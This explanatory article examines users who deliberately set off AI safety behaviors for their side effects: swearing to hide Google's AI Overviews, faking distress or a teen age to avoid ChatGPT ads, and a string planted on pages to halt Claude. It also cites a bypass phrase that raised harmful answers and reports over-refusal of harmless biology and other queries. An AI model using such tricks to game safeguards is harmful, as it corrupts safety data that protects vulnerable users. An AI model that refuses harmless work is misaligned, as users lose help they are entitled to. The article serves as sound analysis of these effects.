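# Users who trigger AI safety behaviors on purpose for their side effects

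## What it means to trigger a safety behavior for its side effects

Google Search often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its list of links. A person who doesn't want the summary can add a swear word to the search, and the summary usually disappears. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI overviews can be bypassed with this simple trick* reports that this appeared to work on the searches the site tried. The person swears only to get the page without the summary.

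Many AI products have safety behaviors, which are things they do differently because they have judged a message, conversation or account to be risky or vulnerable. For example, a chatbot may show a crisis line, refuse part of a request, pass the request to another model or stop showing advertisements. A trigger is the words, content or account signal that sets off a safety behavior. A side effect is a change that comes with the safety behavior but is not the protection itself.

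A safety behavior's protection is easiest to distinguish from its side effects in a product with clear rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Automated checks read every request to the powerful Fable models. If a request concerns a topic such as virology, a less capable Opus model answers instead, which is called fallback. This protects against Fable answering the virology question, but as a side effect, the model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, whatever the user asks next, unless they switch back.

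A staged trigger is one that somebody produces on purpose to get a side effect, without being in the situation the safety behavior is meant for. A genuine trigger comes from someone who is in that situation. The same sentence about wanting to die can be either, depending on who writes it and why. The person staging a trigger doesn't have to be the one using the product. For example, some website owners have put a test string on their pages that made Claude stop when it read them.

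### Bypassing, false alarms and probing

Someone who triggers a safety behavior for its side effects wants it to switch on, while someone trying to bypass a safeguard wants it to stay off. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple bypass on several chatbots by adding "This is for a presentation" to prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. With that sentence added, the share of harmful answers on eating disorders from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 58% to 83%. A clumsy bypass attempt can also trigger a safety behavior without the user meaning to. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lists requests to bypass safety controls among the ChatGPT conversations that carry no ads, so a failed attempt could lead to an ad-free chat that the user didn't ask for.

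In an accidental false alarm, the user wanted an ordinary answer and the system flagged the request anyway. Sometimes the provider knowingly accepts this. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. A later update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Other false alarms come from wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes only the openly harmful words from harmful training examples, leaving innocent phrasing that a model has learned to associate with refusal. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it rejected were closer to this phrasing than the harmless requests it accepted. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes current models as trained to refuse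 potentially harmful requests whether or not the user means harm. The user may not have typed the trigger, since Anthropic's checks on Fable also read files, search results and stored memory.

Probing means setting off a safety behavior to find out what it does. Researchers do this often. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and rated over half of the replies unhelpful or risky. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, most studies of how chatbots answer suicide-related prompts send a single scripted message and grade the reply. A prober learns something from any outcome, including no reaction, while a person who stages a trigger gains only if the side effect occurs. By this standard, the journalists who tried swearing at Google were probing, and a reader who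 made a habit of it to keep the summary away would be staging. Probing and staging can be hard to tell apart. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on an AI agent's own blog, describes how someone put Claude's test string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page and announced it as a test, but the agent's session ended every time it fetched the page.

It is seldom possible to tell from a log which of these happened. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, the program receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and a category that names the policy area. Neither field records a motive, so a student with an honest toxicology question, someone looking for a gap in the filter, a tester and a person who wants a different model can all leave the same entry. The provider may have more information, such as the full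 text or the account's history. It might then notice a user who attaches the same sad sentence to every shopping question, but not one who sends a single well-written message.

Sometimes the only way to learn why a user set off a safety flag is to ask them. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians contacted people who set off suicide alerts while using a mental health chatbot, either through a questionnaire or in conversation. In the second phase, 172 of 650 participants set off alerts. The clinicians reached 73 of them, leaving only the flag and the transcript as evidence for the other 99. Of the 71 follow-up screens completed, some of them repeats with the same person, 30 were negative, 40 showed a risk that was not acute and one showed an acute risk. One participant said in an interview,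 "I was just talking about my history." A negative screen does not mean that the person staged the alert, since they may have felt better by then or may not have wanted to discuss it with a stranger.

### When staging pays

Whether a staged trigger is worth the trouble depends on four quantities. It pays when

p(b − k) > e

Here p is the chance that the trigger works, b is the value of the side effect to the person, k is the disadvantage to them of being in the safety mode, and e is the effort of producing the trigger. The person always makes the effort e, but gets b and bears k only if the trigger works. The average gain is therefore p(b − k) − e, and staging the trigger is worthwhile when that is above zero.

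Providers influence p by how they interpret a conversation. Under OpenAI's ad rules, a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible for ads, so one sad sentence may not be enough to block them.

The cost k takes more forms than the other terms. The user may get weaker content or none, as when Opus answers in place of Fable. The user may also leave a record that outlasts the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time when a serious safety concern arises. The cost can also be money. Anthropic charges for some Fable requests that its classifiers stop before any output, which it says is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". In the study by Glasner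 and colleagues, the one acute case led to a welfare check in which police met the participant in person, and someone who had staged the same answers would have faced the same visit.

This example uses invented numbers, all in seconds. A user of a free chatbot would give up 30 seconds to have a conversation without ads, so b = 30. The more cautious answers in the safety mode add 10 seconds of extra questions, so k = 10, and typing a made-up remark about a bereavement takes 5 seconds, so e = 5. If the remark works half the time, the left side is 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10, which is more than 5, so staging is worthwhile. The break-even chance is 5 / 20, or one in four. If the system ignores passing remarks and p falls to 0.2, the left side drops to 4 and the trick is no longer worth typing. Raising k to 28 also removes the incentive, because even a remark that always works then gains the user only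 2 seconds for 5 seconds of effort.

The value b must be what the person gains over the best alternative. An open switch, meaning an ordinary setting that gives the same benefit without a safety trigger, can bring b close to zero. Fable users, for example, can choose an Opus model from the picker, so they have little reason to invent a virology question to reach one.

The condition closely resembles rules in research on strategic classification, which studies people who change a classifier's inputs to get a better decision. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), a firm accepts or rejects people based on observable features. A person alters those features, without changing their true label, only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance that is worth more than the effort of the change. Setting p to 1 and k to 0 in the condition gives the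 same rule, b > e. The usual models can leave out p because they assume people know the classifier perfectly, an assumption that *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticizes. That paper also counts the effort of changes that fail, as e does here. The condition needs k because a flag brings restrictions along with the benefit.

Many ordinary users of recommendation systems reason like this, at least roughly. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in a lab experiment that participants, including older ones, changed their behavior when they believed it would bring better recommendations. In the survey afterwards, around 47% clearly described doing so on their own platforms, 28% said they did not, and the remaining answers were ambiguous. Skipping a song to steer a playlist is much milder than faking a crisis, so the survey is weak evidence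 of how many people would trigger a safety behavior on purpose, though it makes it hard to assume that nobody would.

### Classifiers and their errors

Most safety behaviors rely on a classifier, a model that sorts messages, conversations or accounts into categories such as flagged and not flagged. Three numbers describe how a classifier performs on a given population. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are genuine, recall is the share of genuine cases that are flagged, and the base rate is how common genuine cases are among all users or messages.

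Stamatis and colleagues published counts that show all three. They studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They randomly drew 600 conversations from a pool of 20,000 and asked clinicians to mark those with suicidal or self-harm content. They then compared the clinicians' labels with flags from a language model they used to audit Ash.

| | Genuine, according to clinicians | Not genuine | Total |
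|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

Six of the 600 conversations were genuine cases, a base rate of 1%. The auditing model flagged all six, though with so few cases its true recall could be as low as 54%. It also flagged five harmless conversations, so its precision was 6 out of 11, or 54.5%. Those five were fewer than 1% of the harmless conversations, but they made up nearly half of the flags because there were 99 harmless conversations for every genuine case.

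Rarer events make this much worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With that base rate and the error rates from the table, a million conversations would contain 100 genuine cases and produce about 8,400 false flags, so precision would be a little over 1%.

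If a reviewer recognizes that a trigger was staged, it counts as a flagged case that is not genuine. Five more such cases would lower the table's precision to 37.5% and leave recall unchanged. A convincing staged trigger is a bigger problem because the clinicians judged only the transcripts and did not interview the users, so they would have counted a well-acted crisis as genuine. That would raise both measured precision and the apparent base rate.

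Providers reuse such data, often assuming that people's behavior reflects the people themselves and not the algorithm they are using. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) describes this assumption for platforms in general. Staged triggers violate it, which could distort safety telemetry, training data and evaluations. In safety telemetry, the counts and rates a provider computes from its safety systems, users who stage triggers would be counted as people at risk. This could inflate figures such as OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress. If training data included staged triggers labeled "genuine", a classifier would learn the wording of people who are acting. This could happen wherever developers train on real usage, as they did for Ash's live classifier. Evaluations would include staged conversations if developers took test conversations from the same traffic.

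### How strong the evidence is

Deliberate use is well documented for Google Search and for Claude's refusal test string. Users shared the Google swearing trick on social media, and journalists confirmed it. It is uncertain why the trick works. Government Technology relays only a guess by the news site Ars Technica that Google's model avoids swearing, so calling this a safety behavior is an inference. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr describes adding Claude's test string to every page of a blog to reduce AI-generated spam, which is direct evidence of motive. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that the string has since stopped working and that Anthropic had patched it as of May 2026.

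The published rules for ads in ChatGPT establish little more than an incentive. In The Blaze's *ChatGPT says it is not sharing your conversations with advertisers*, a commentator predicts that people will use the ad-free topics as workarounds, but this is only a prediction. The evidence on model switching in ChatGPT is similar. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, and Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the switch is temporary and happens per message. Both sources describe a mechanism that someone could exploit, but neither shows that anyone has. Anthropic's account of fallback from Fable also documents only the mechanism, and the incentive to exploit it looks weak because of the model picker.

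OpenAI's published weekly estimates don't include a count of staged triggers, so any estimate of how much staging distorts them has to be calculated from assumed rates. Suicide threats made to get a hospital bed are only an analogy for chatbot cases, because they occur in psychiatry, where a clinician can question the person face to face.

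## Swearing at Google Search to remove the AI summary

The swearing trick became widely known at the end of January 2025, about eight months after Google launched AI Overviews. Nobody seems sure who noticed it first. SlashGear's *The Weird, Yet Useful Trick That Seems To Turn Off Google AI* mentions posts on Tumblr and credits a Bluesky user, Nino Cipri, for bringing it to the site's attention. Ars Technica then tested it, and several other outlets followed within days. In *An Update to My Fix*, a Daily Kos blogger read about the trick on Gizmodo, tried it and reported that it worked, calling the summaries inaccurate and, above all, annoying. This is first-hand evidence of deliberate use and its motive, though from only one person.

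### What the press tests found

Ars Technica's test is the most informative because it included milder words. According to Government Technology's *Does the 'curse to disable Google AI' trick really work?*, the reporters searched for "how do you turn off [adjective] Google AI results" with different adjectives. The AI overview never appeared with swear words and always appeared with gentler adjectives such as "lousy".

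The gentler adjectives are a useful comparison because Google doesn't show an overview for every search. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that overviews appear when its systems determine that generative AI can be especially helpful. Any change of wording might affect that decision, so comparing a clean query with a sweary one can't show that the profanity removed the overview. Adding "lousy" also changes the wording and expresses much the same annoyance, but the overview stayed.

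The other outlets ran simpler before-and-after comparisons, and the AI overview disappeared each time they added a swear word. Tom's Guide tested "How do you remove AI overviews?" and "What is Tom's Guide?" Gizmodo's *Add F\*cking to Your Google Searches to Neutralize AI Summaries* asked how large Yale's student body is, although its two queries also differ in a preposition. SlashGear asked how to stop a dog from snoring.

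These articles don't give the number of searches behind their results, and it was probably small. If a reporter tried ten swear words and all ten worked, the true success rate could still be as low as 69% at the 95% confidence level.

The position of the word may not matter much. SlashGear put it in the middle of the question about the dog, and the overview disappeared. With the word at the end of "What is SlashGear", a snippet disappeared instead (an extract from a web page that Google shows above the links). This is only an impression from a few examples, because none of these outlets describes moving the same swear word around within one query.

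### Why the summary disappears

None of these outlets quotes an explanation from Google, and their own explanations are guesses. Android Authority's *Want to turn off AI Overviews?* (2025) gives the "prevailing theory" that Google is trying to keep its AI from swearing back at users, so it shuts down any prompt containing profanity. Gizmodo speculates that Google trained Gemini to avoid repeating expletives. Tom's Guide suggests the word may set off the AI's "safety protocols". Their agreement is weak evidence, since all three articles cite Ars Technica's report and could have taken the idea from it.

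An older rule might also be responsible. Search Engine Roundtable's *All Of Google Search Content Policies In One Place* (2021) lists "Vulgar language & profanity" among the policies for search features, three years before AI Overviews existed. A summary that repeated the user's swear word might break such a policy. This would fit the missing snippet better than the Gemini theory, because a snippet is text from a web page and needs no language model. However, the evidence for the missing snippet comes from one search by one outlet.

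Google may also omit the summary for a reason unrelated to safety. Its systems might have learned that people who swear in a search are mostly venting or looking for a forum thread, and that a summary seldom helps them. Ars Technica's comparison makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people may use "lousy" and swear words in different kinds of searches. Swearing at Google is a staged trigger only if Google withholds the overview because it treats profanity as a risk.

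It is unclear whether the trick still works in late 2026. Gizmodo expected Google to close the loophole, while SlashGear thought tricks like this would last for a while because companies have to moderate content. The press tests date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published one recently. Anyone could repeat Ars Technica's test in a few minutes, but a missing overview proves little by itself, so they would need to include the mild adjectives again for comparison.

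### The missing off switch

Users have a reason to try this because, according to Google's help page, AI Overviews are "a core Google Search feature" and "Features cannot be turned off." Users can select a Web filter that shows only text links, but only after searching. Google also says on the page that it is updating its Search settings. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) reports that there was still no off switch as of October 2026.

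Schools have the same problem. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found no setting that lets children and teenagers use Google Search without its AI features. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Google was taking its search engine away from schools that banned the AI. Google replied that it was giving schools more choice, and that overviews there would guide students through problems step by step. Schools still couldn't remove the overviews through Google. *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Los Angeles's school district disabled them anyway with a third-party filter.

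Google argues that few people want to avoid the summaries. A spokesperson told WIRED that people find Search more helpful with them and use the Web filter for only "a tiny fraction of searches", according to *How to Hide Google's AI Overviews From Your Search Results* (2026). Gizmodo, by contrast, suggests that if people regularly find ways to disable the summaries, they may not want them.

Both arguments are weak. The overview is already on the screen by the time a user can click the Web filter, so many people who would turn it off for good may not bother. The spokesperson's figure also covers only people who use the Web filter. On the other hand, a trick can spread widely on social media and still have few regular users. There is no public count of people who swear at Google for this reason.

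### Other ways to remove it

The alternatives differ in effort, and also in how clearly they tell Google what the user wants.

| Method | Effort | What Google can infer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear word | One word per search | Little: the user may be angry, or may want adult content | Can change the results |
| Web filter | A click or two after each search | The user wants plain links this time | Also removes news and fact panels |
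| Address parameter "udm=14" | One setup in Chrome, then nothing | The user wants plain links every time | Same losses as the Web filter, and it may break |
| "-ai" | Four keystrokes per search, with the space | Officially, the user wants pages without the word "ai" | Fails on searches about AI |
| Browser extension | One installation | Probably nothing, if it only hides the overview on the user's screen | The extension has to support the user's language |
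| "Bad overview" button | A click under the overview | The user disliked this overview | Removes nothing |

The address parameter is a short code in the web address that opens the Web filter directly. Corbett gives six-step instructions for making it Chrome's default. Afterwards, Corbett noticed fewer suggestions in the search bar and could no longer use it as a calculator. Tedium's *&udm=14*, a site that adds the code for the user, warns that Google sometimes introduces "random breaking changes". For someone who accepts these drawbacks, the parameter is close to an official setting for turning off the AI summary.

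In a Google search, a minus sign excludes pages containing the word that follows, so "-ai" is a command to exclude pages containing "ai", even though it looks like a request to leave out the AI. BetaNews' *How to quickly remove AI results from Google Search* found that "What is AI -AI" returns no results, while "What is AI -hal" works fine. The WIRED article reports that arbitrary letters or numbers after the dash also remove the overview. The missing overview is therefore a by-product of the exclusion command, and the command alone doesn't show whether the user wanted to avoid the AI. For example, somebody who searches for "jaguar -car" may only want to read about the animal.

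Microsoft's search engine, Bing, officially supports the same "-ai" command. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Touts Two Methods To Turn Off AI In Search*, reports that Microsoft tells users who don't want AI features to add "-ai" to a query or install its browser extension. A Bing search ending in "-ai" is therefore a fairly accurate sign that the user doesn't want AI features. Schwartz finds it odd that Bing removed its ordinary setting for this, so users now have to type the command every time or install the extension.

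Adding "-ai" to a search removes the same summary with about as much typing, but a swear word may be easier to remember. People also seem to enjoy swearing, a benefit that an off switch wouldn't provide. Gizmodo calls it "much more cathartic" than the other methods, and Tom's Guide writes that it "feels pretty good".

However, Google also treats the swear word as a search term. Government Technology reports a warning that this can alter the links, particularly for people who haven't enabled SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results. According to Google, offensive pages are more likely to appear when their language closely matches the query's. This probably matters little for a question about a snoring dog. It matters more for a medical question, because the swear word may favor casual forum posts over hospital pages when the user removed the summary to get better sources.

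### What the searches look like to Google

According to its help page, Google uses people's interactions with Search, including their queries, to develop its generative AI. Trained reviewers label some of this data after Google disconnects it from users' accounts. Google hasn't published how it records a missing overview, so any account of how the trick affects its data depends on assumptions.

The user who typed Gizmodo's question about Yale may have been calm and wanted the enrollment figure from Yale's own site. A reviewer who sees a swear word, a factual question and a results page without a summary would naturally assume the user was irritated. A crude word filter might even classify a sweary question about a "student body" as sexual. If Google's systems record the missing overview as a safety decision, the entry looks like a safeguard that worked as intended.

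In a hypothetical example, 2,000 out of a million searches contain a swear word, and half of those express real anger or sexual intent. A classifier that flags every search with a swear word therefore has a precision of 50%. If people then add a swear word to another 5,000 searches only to remove the summary, the classifier flags 7,000 searches. Only the original 1,000 express anger or sexual intent, so precision falls to about 14%. Someone who looked only at the number of flags would wrongly conclude that such searches had become three and a half times as common.

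Google could detect some of these searches. If a user searches without swearing, sees an overview and immediately repeats the search with a swear word, the motive is fairly obvious, but a reviewer would need to see both searches together to notice it. People who swear on the first attempt leave no such clue, although a sudden rise in profanity in the week the trick spread would suggest that something other than anger had changed.

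The trick can also make the overviews look more popular than they are. Suppose 1,000 people see an overview and 100 dislike it. A survey of everyone who saw it would find 10% dissatisfied. If 50 of those 100 start swearing to avoid it, the same survey reaches 950 people and finds 50 dissatisfied, or about 5%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Every method that stops the overview from appearing has this effect, but Google can count the people who leave by using the Web filter, while those who swear may appear in its data as angry.

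## ChatGPT shows no ads in sensitive conversations or to minors

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial of ads in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI promised to show no ads to users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were minors. It also promised no ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics.

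By October the ads had spread to 89 countries, and more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Anyone who dislikes seeing the ads has a reason to seem distressed or underage.

### Which conversations have no ads

OpenAI's placement policy of November 20, 2026 has two lists of conversations where ads don't appear. The "brand-unsafe" list mainly protects advertisers, who don't want their products next to graphic violence, piracy, gambling, weapons or political campaigning. The "sensitive user contexts" list protects the user. It covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them, significant mental distress, and hardships such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing or serious money trouble. A suicide crisis is on the brand-unsafe list, although the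 reasons for protecting users in sensitive contexts apply to it at least as strongly.

Keeping ads out of crisis conversations protects users because ChatGPT matches ads to the topic and places them below the answer. Somebody asking for recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI accepts personal loan ads from approved lenders in the US, so without this protection, somebody who has just written that they can't pay the rent could see a loan offer when they are least able to judge it. People might also stop telling a chatbot about their troubles if doing so brought up ads.

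OpenAI gives a milder reason, that an ad could feel "intrusive or inappropriate" at a vulnerable moment. Benji Shomair, who runs its advertising business, gave a commercial reason in The Media Leader's *OpenAI wants $100bn of ad revenue. But it can't 'guarantee' brand safety* (2026). Shomair said a badly placed ad hurts OpenAI more than the advertiser because it damages users' trust.

Not seeing ads protects a grieving user, while someone who invents a bereavement just gets a cleaner page. This makes ads harder to deal with than fallback from Fable, where Anthropic could return the user to Fable after the virology question without losing any of the protection. If OpenAI put ads back into sensitive conversations to discourage people from staging them, it would also show ads to people in real trouble.

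The exclusion isn't certain to work even for them. When The Media Leader asked for 100% certainty that no ad would appear in these conversations, Shomair said that the system is automated, as on other platforms, and that such systems "aspire as much as possible to capture everything."

### Why one sad sentence may not be enough

Under its policy, OpenAI considers a conversation's subject, whether that subject is central, and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. If a user writes "my father died last month" and then spends twenty messages comparing running shoes, the death is arguably a passing reference, which does "not necessarily" exclude ads. To make exclusion more likely, the user would have to keep mentioning the death, which takes effort and would probably fill the answers about shoes with condolences. A single mention might sometimes be enough, but users can't tell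 from the policy how likely that is.

Under the policy, educational or fictional framing doesn't automatically make a conversation eligible for ads, so a user may get an ad-free chat by asking for a gory short story, without lying about themselves. This probably works less well with sad stories, because the entry on personal vulnerability concerns "a real person's" hardship, and a story about an imaginary widow doesn't obviously qualify.

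A person who only wants to avoid ads has little reason to fake a crisis when the brand-unsafe list offers easier subjects, such as poker bets or campaign speeches. However, the conversation would have to be about one of those subjects, which doesn't help someone shopping for running shoes. Google's swearing trick probably doesn't work here either, because profanity excludes ads only when it is central to the content. Weapons are also on the list, but they are a risky choice because OpenAI can end chats fixated on violence, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

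Bringing up health used to be an easy way to avoid ads, but OpenAI has since narrowed that exclusion. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default where people ask for medical, legal or financial advice. SE Ranking, a search marketing company, found ads on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried. Ads also appeared on its prompts about relationships and about news and politics, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. These results show that a sensitive-sounding topic is not enough to keep ads away. They don't show that OpenAI broke its rules, since a question about the price of a dental implant isn't a personal health crisis.

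SE Ranking's figure also means that about 71% of those healthcare prompts brought no ad, so users would find it hard to tell whether a trick works. If someone added a sad remark to five such questions, and each had a 71% chance of being ad-free regardless of the remark, all five would be ad-free about 18% of the time (0.71⁵). A few posts from people who said the trick worked for them would therefore be weak evidence that it does.

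### How ChatGPT decides that someone is a minor

A sensitive remark removes ads from one conversation at most, whereas an under-18 label removes them from the whole account. The simplest way to get the label is to give an age between 13 and 17 at sign-up. OpenAI also predicts ages with a model it began rolling out in January 2026. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it and how long the account has existed. The stated age is another signal, but the prediction can override it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age.

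Since August 18, 2026, OpenAI has put people with the label into ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version built around schoolwork. If a teenager seems to want a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can steer them toward Study Mode, which works through the problem with guiding questions. ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks, avoids romantic language and reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme dieting advice. Rijo reports that it will also stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

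An adult can get the teen protections removed by choosing "Verify age" in the account settings. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms the person is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the protections and stops predicting the account's age. Ads can then return if the account is free.

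Getting classified as a minor by talking like a teenager seems to be hard. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes how Common Sense Media testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. When the testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, ChatGPT answered as if they were but left the accounts classified as adult.

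Fowler rightly presents this as a failure to protect children. It also means that an adult could not have escaped ads this way within a week. Typing 1,000 prompts at ten seconds each would take almost three hours. A longer attempt might succeed, since OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns over time.

Giving a false birth date is much easier, but it requires a new account, because users can't edit an existing account's date in settings. The new account would start without the old chats and memories. The benefit would also be temporary. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the company is gradually introducing automatic moves to the adult version, with about a week's notice. Someone who claimed to be 13 might have as long as five years, or less if the age model classified them as an adult sooner.

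### What an adult would gain and lose

The label's value to a user depends on the other ways to avoid ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a free setting called Ads-Free. Users on the free plan can turn it on by choosing to change plan in the ad controls, but they get lower message limits and lose some tools, which may include image generation and deep research. Temporary Chats, which don't use or update ChatGPT's memory, also show no ads, according to the same page.

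| Way to avoid ads | What it covers | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive remark | One conversation, if it works | Time, and answers that stick to the subject |
| Under-18 label | The whole account, until OpenAI decides the owner is an adult | Mature content and some features |
| Ads-Free setting | The whole account, on the free plan only | Messages and some tools |
| Temporary Chat | One conversation | Memory |
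| Browser ad blocker | The website | Nothing on the website, but ads remain in the apps |
| Plus plan | The whole account | At least $20 a month |

The row on ad blockers relies on Ghostery's *How to Block Ads on ChatGPT*, a guide by a company that makes one.

Users can turn on Ads-Free openly, which should make staging much less attractive, but it gives them fewer messages and tools. The under-18 label doesn't seem to have this drawback. OpenAI describes ChatGPT for Teens as the same capable ChatGPT with extra protections, and its help pages mention some feature limits but no smaller message allowance. An adult with the label could probably keep the normal free limits and see no ads. In the condition for when staging is worthwhile, the benefit b is then the extra messages and tools, because the person could already remove the ads with Ads-Free.

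The difference is larger for people on Go. The Blaze gives the price as $8 a month, and Go subscribers still see ads. They can't use Ads-Free without returning to the free plan, so the only official way to avoid ads on a paid plan is to upgrade to Plus for at least $12 more a month. Teenagers see no ads on any plan, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. A Go subscriber who would upgrade only to avoid ads could therefore save $144 a year by being taken for a minor, though they would miss Plus's other advantages.

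How much the label affects someone depends heavily on what they use ChatGPT for. Someone who asks for recipes, spreadsheet formulas and travel plans would hardly notice it, apart from an occasional break reminder or a suggestion to use Study Mode. A crime novelist would quickly run into the limits on violence. An adult who wants milder content doesn't need the label, because OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes an ordinary setting for that.

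### Suggestions, but no reports of use

The Blaze, which predicted workarounds, and Stuff, a South African technology site, both noticed the loophole before the ads appeared. In January 2026, Stuff suggested that it "could be the new meta" (gaming slang for the best current strategy) to let ChatGPT mark you as underage, if you didn't mind losing the restricted content. It also thought such an account would suffer fewer invasions of privacy. In August, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* singled out the absence of ads among the changes for teenagers, but it explains how adults can get out of the teen version.

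There don't seem to be any published reports of people faking distress or accepting a teen label to avoid ads, so the evidence for ChatGPT is weaker than for Google Search.

The adults who have complained in public wanted the label removed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying customers stuck in the teen version, some of whom also objected to the age check. One Reddit user threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. However, most of them were probably not thinking about ads, which OpenAI had not yet introduced or had only just begun to test. Adults who were pleased with the label would also have no reason to post about it.

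Stuff's suggestion isn't quite staging, because the adult doesn't cause the false alarm on purpose. The model mistakes the adult for a teenager, and the adult chooses not to correct it. Entering a false birth date to avoid ads would be staging. In both cases, OpenAI wrongly labels the adult a teenager.

### How silent adults would bias the age model

OpenAI says that deploying age prediction helps it learn which signals improve accuracy. It hasn't explained in detail how it uses age checks for this, so the following example, with invented numbers, assumes the simplest method, which counts a label as correct unless the user has it changed.

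Suppose the model labels 100,000 accounts as under 18, and 20,000 of them belong to adults. Half of these adults dislike the restrictions; 6,000 verify their age and 4,000 refuse to show their face to Persona. The other 10,000 are happy without ads and do nothing.

| | Accounts | What OpenAI would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 80,000 | Correct label |
| Adults who verify their age | 6,000 | Wrong label, now corrected |
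| Adults who object but refuse the check | 4,000 | Correct label |
| Adults who like having no ads | 10,000 | Correct label |

OpenAI would count 6,000 errors and put the model's precision at 94%, when it is really 80%. If another 5,000 adults then opened accounts with false birth dates, true precision would fall to about 76%. Measured precision would rise slightly to 94.3%, because there would still be 6,000 corrections, now out of 105,000 accounts.

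The remaining errors would also be lopsided, because the adults who verify their age are likely to want something the teen version withholds, such as violent fiction or romantic roleplay. Those who stay silent are more likely to ask about recipes and spreadsheets. If OpenAI trained the next model on these labels, the model would learn from the corrections that people who write violent fiction may be adults, but thousands of adults with everyday questions would still be labeled as minors. The model might then mislabel more such adults, who again wouldn't complain. The many correctly labeled adults would limit the damage, since plenty of them ask for recipes too. The effect should therefore be strongest for accounts that already look borderline, such as new ones used mostly in the evening.

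Minors whom ChatGPT mistakes for adults also have a reason not to report the error, since they get the unrestricted version. In March 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the age system had mistaken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be around 12 million people. This error is also harder to correct, because OpenAI doesn't show the "Verify age" option to accounts it already classifies as adult, although it lets teenagers object when it is about to move them to the adult version or has just done so.

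Almost every correction therefore changes a label from minor to adult. If OpenAI trained the model only on corrections, without also treating unchallenged labels as correct, it would reverse the bias. The model would gradually classify more borderline accounts as adult, and more real teenagers would lose their protections. OpenAI would cause similar harm if it required stronger evidence of youth before applying the minor label, to stop adults from gaming it. Common Sense Media's test suggests that the system already requires a lot of evidence.

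Checking a random sample of accounts would give a better estimate than waiting for complaints. In the first version of the example, if OpenAI asked the users of 1,000 randomly chosen accounts labeled under 18 to verify their age, and all of them did, it would find about 200 adults. In practice, adults who like not seeing ads would be among the first to refuse. OpenAI could remove that motive by promising that nobody in the sample would start seeing ads because of the result.

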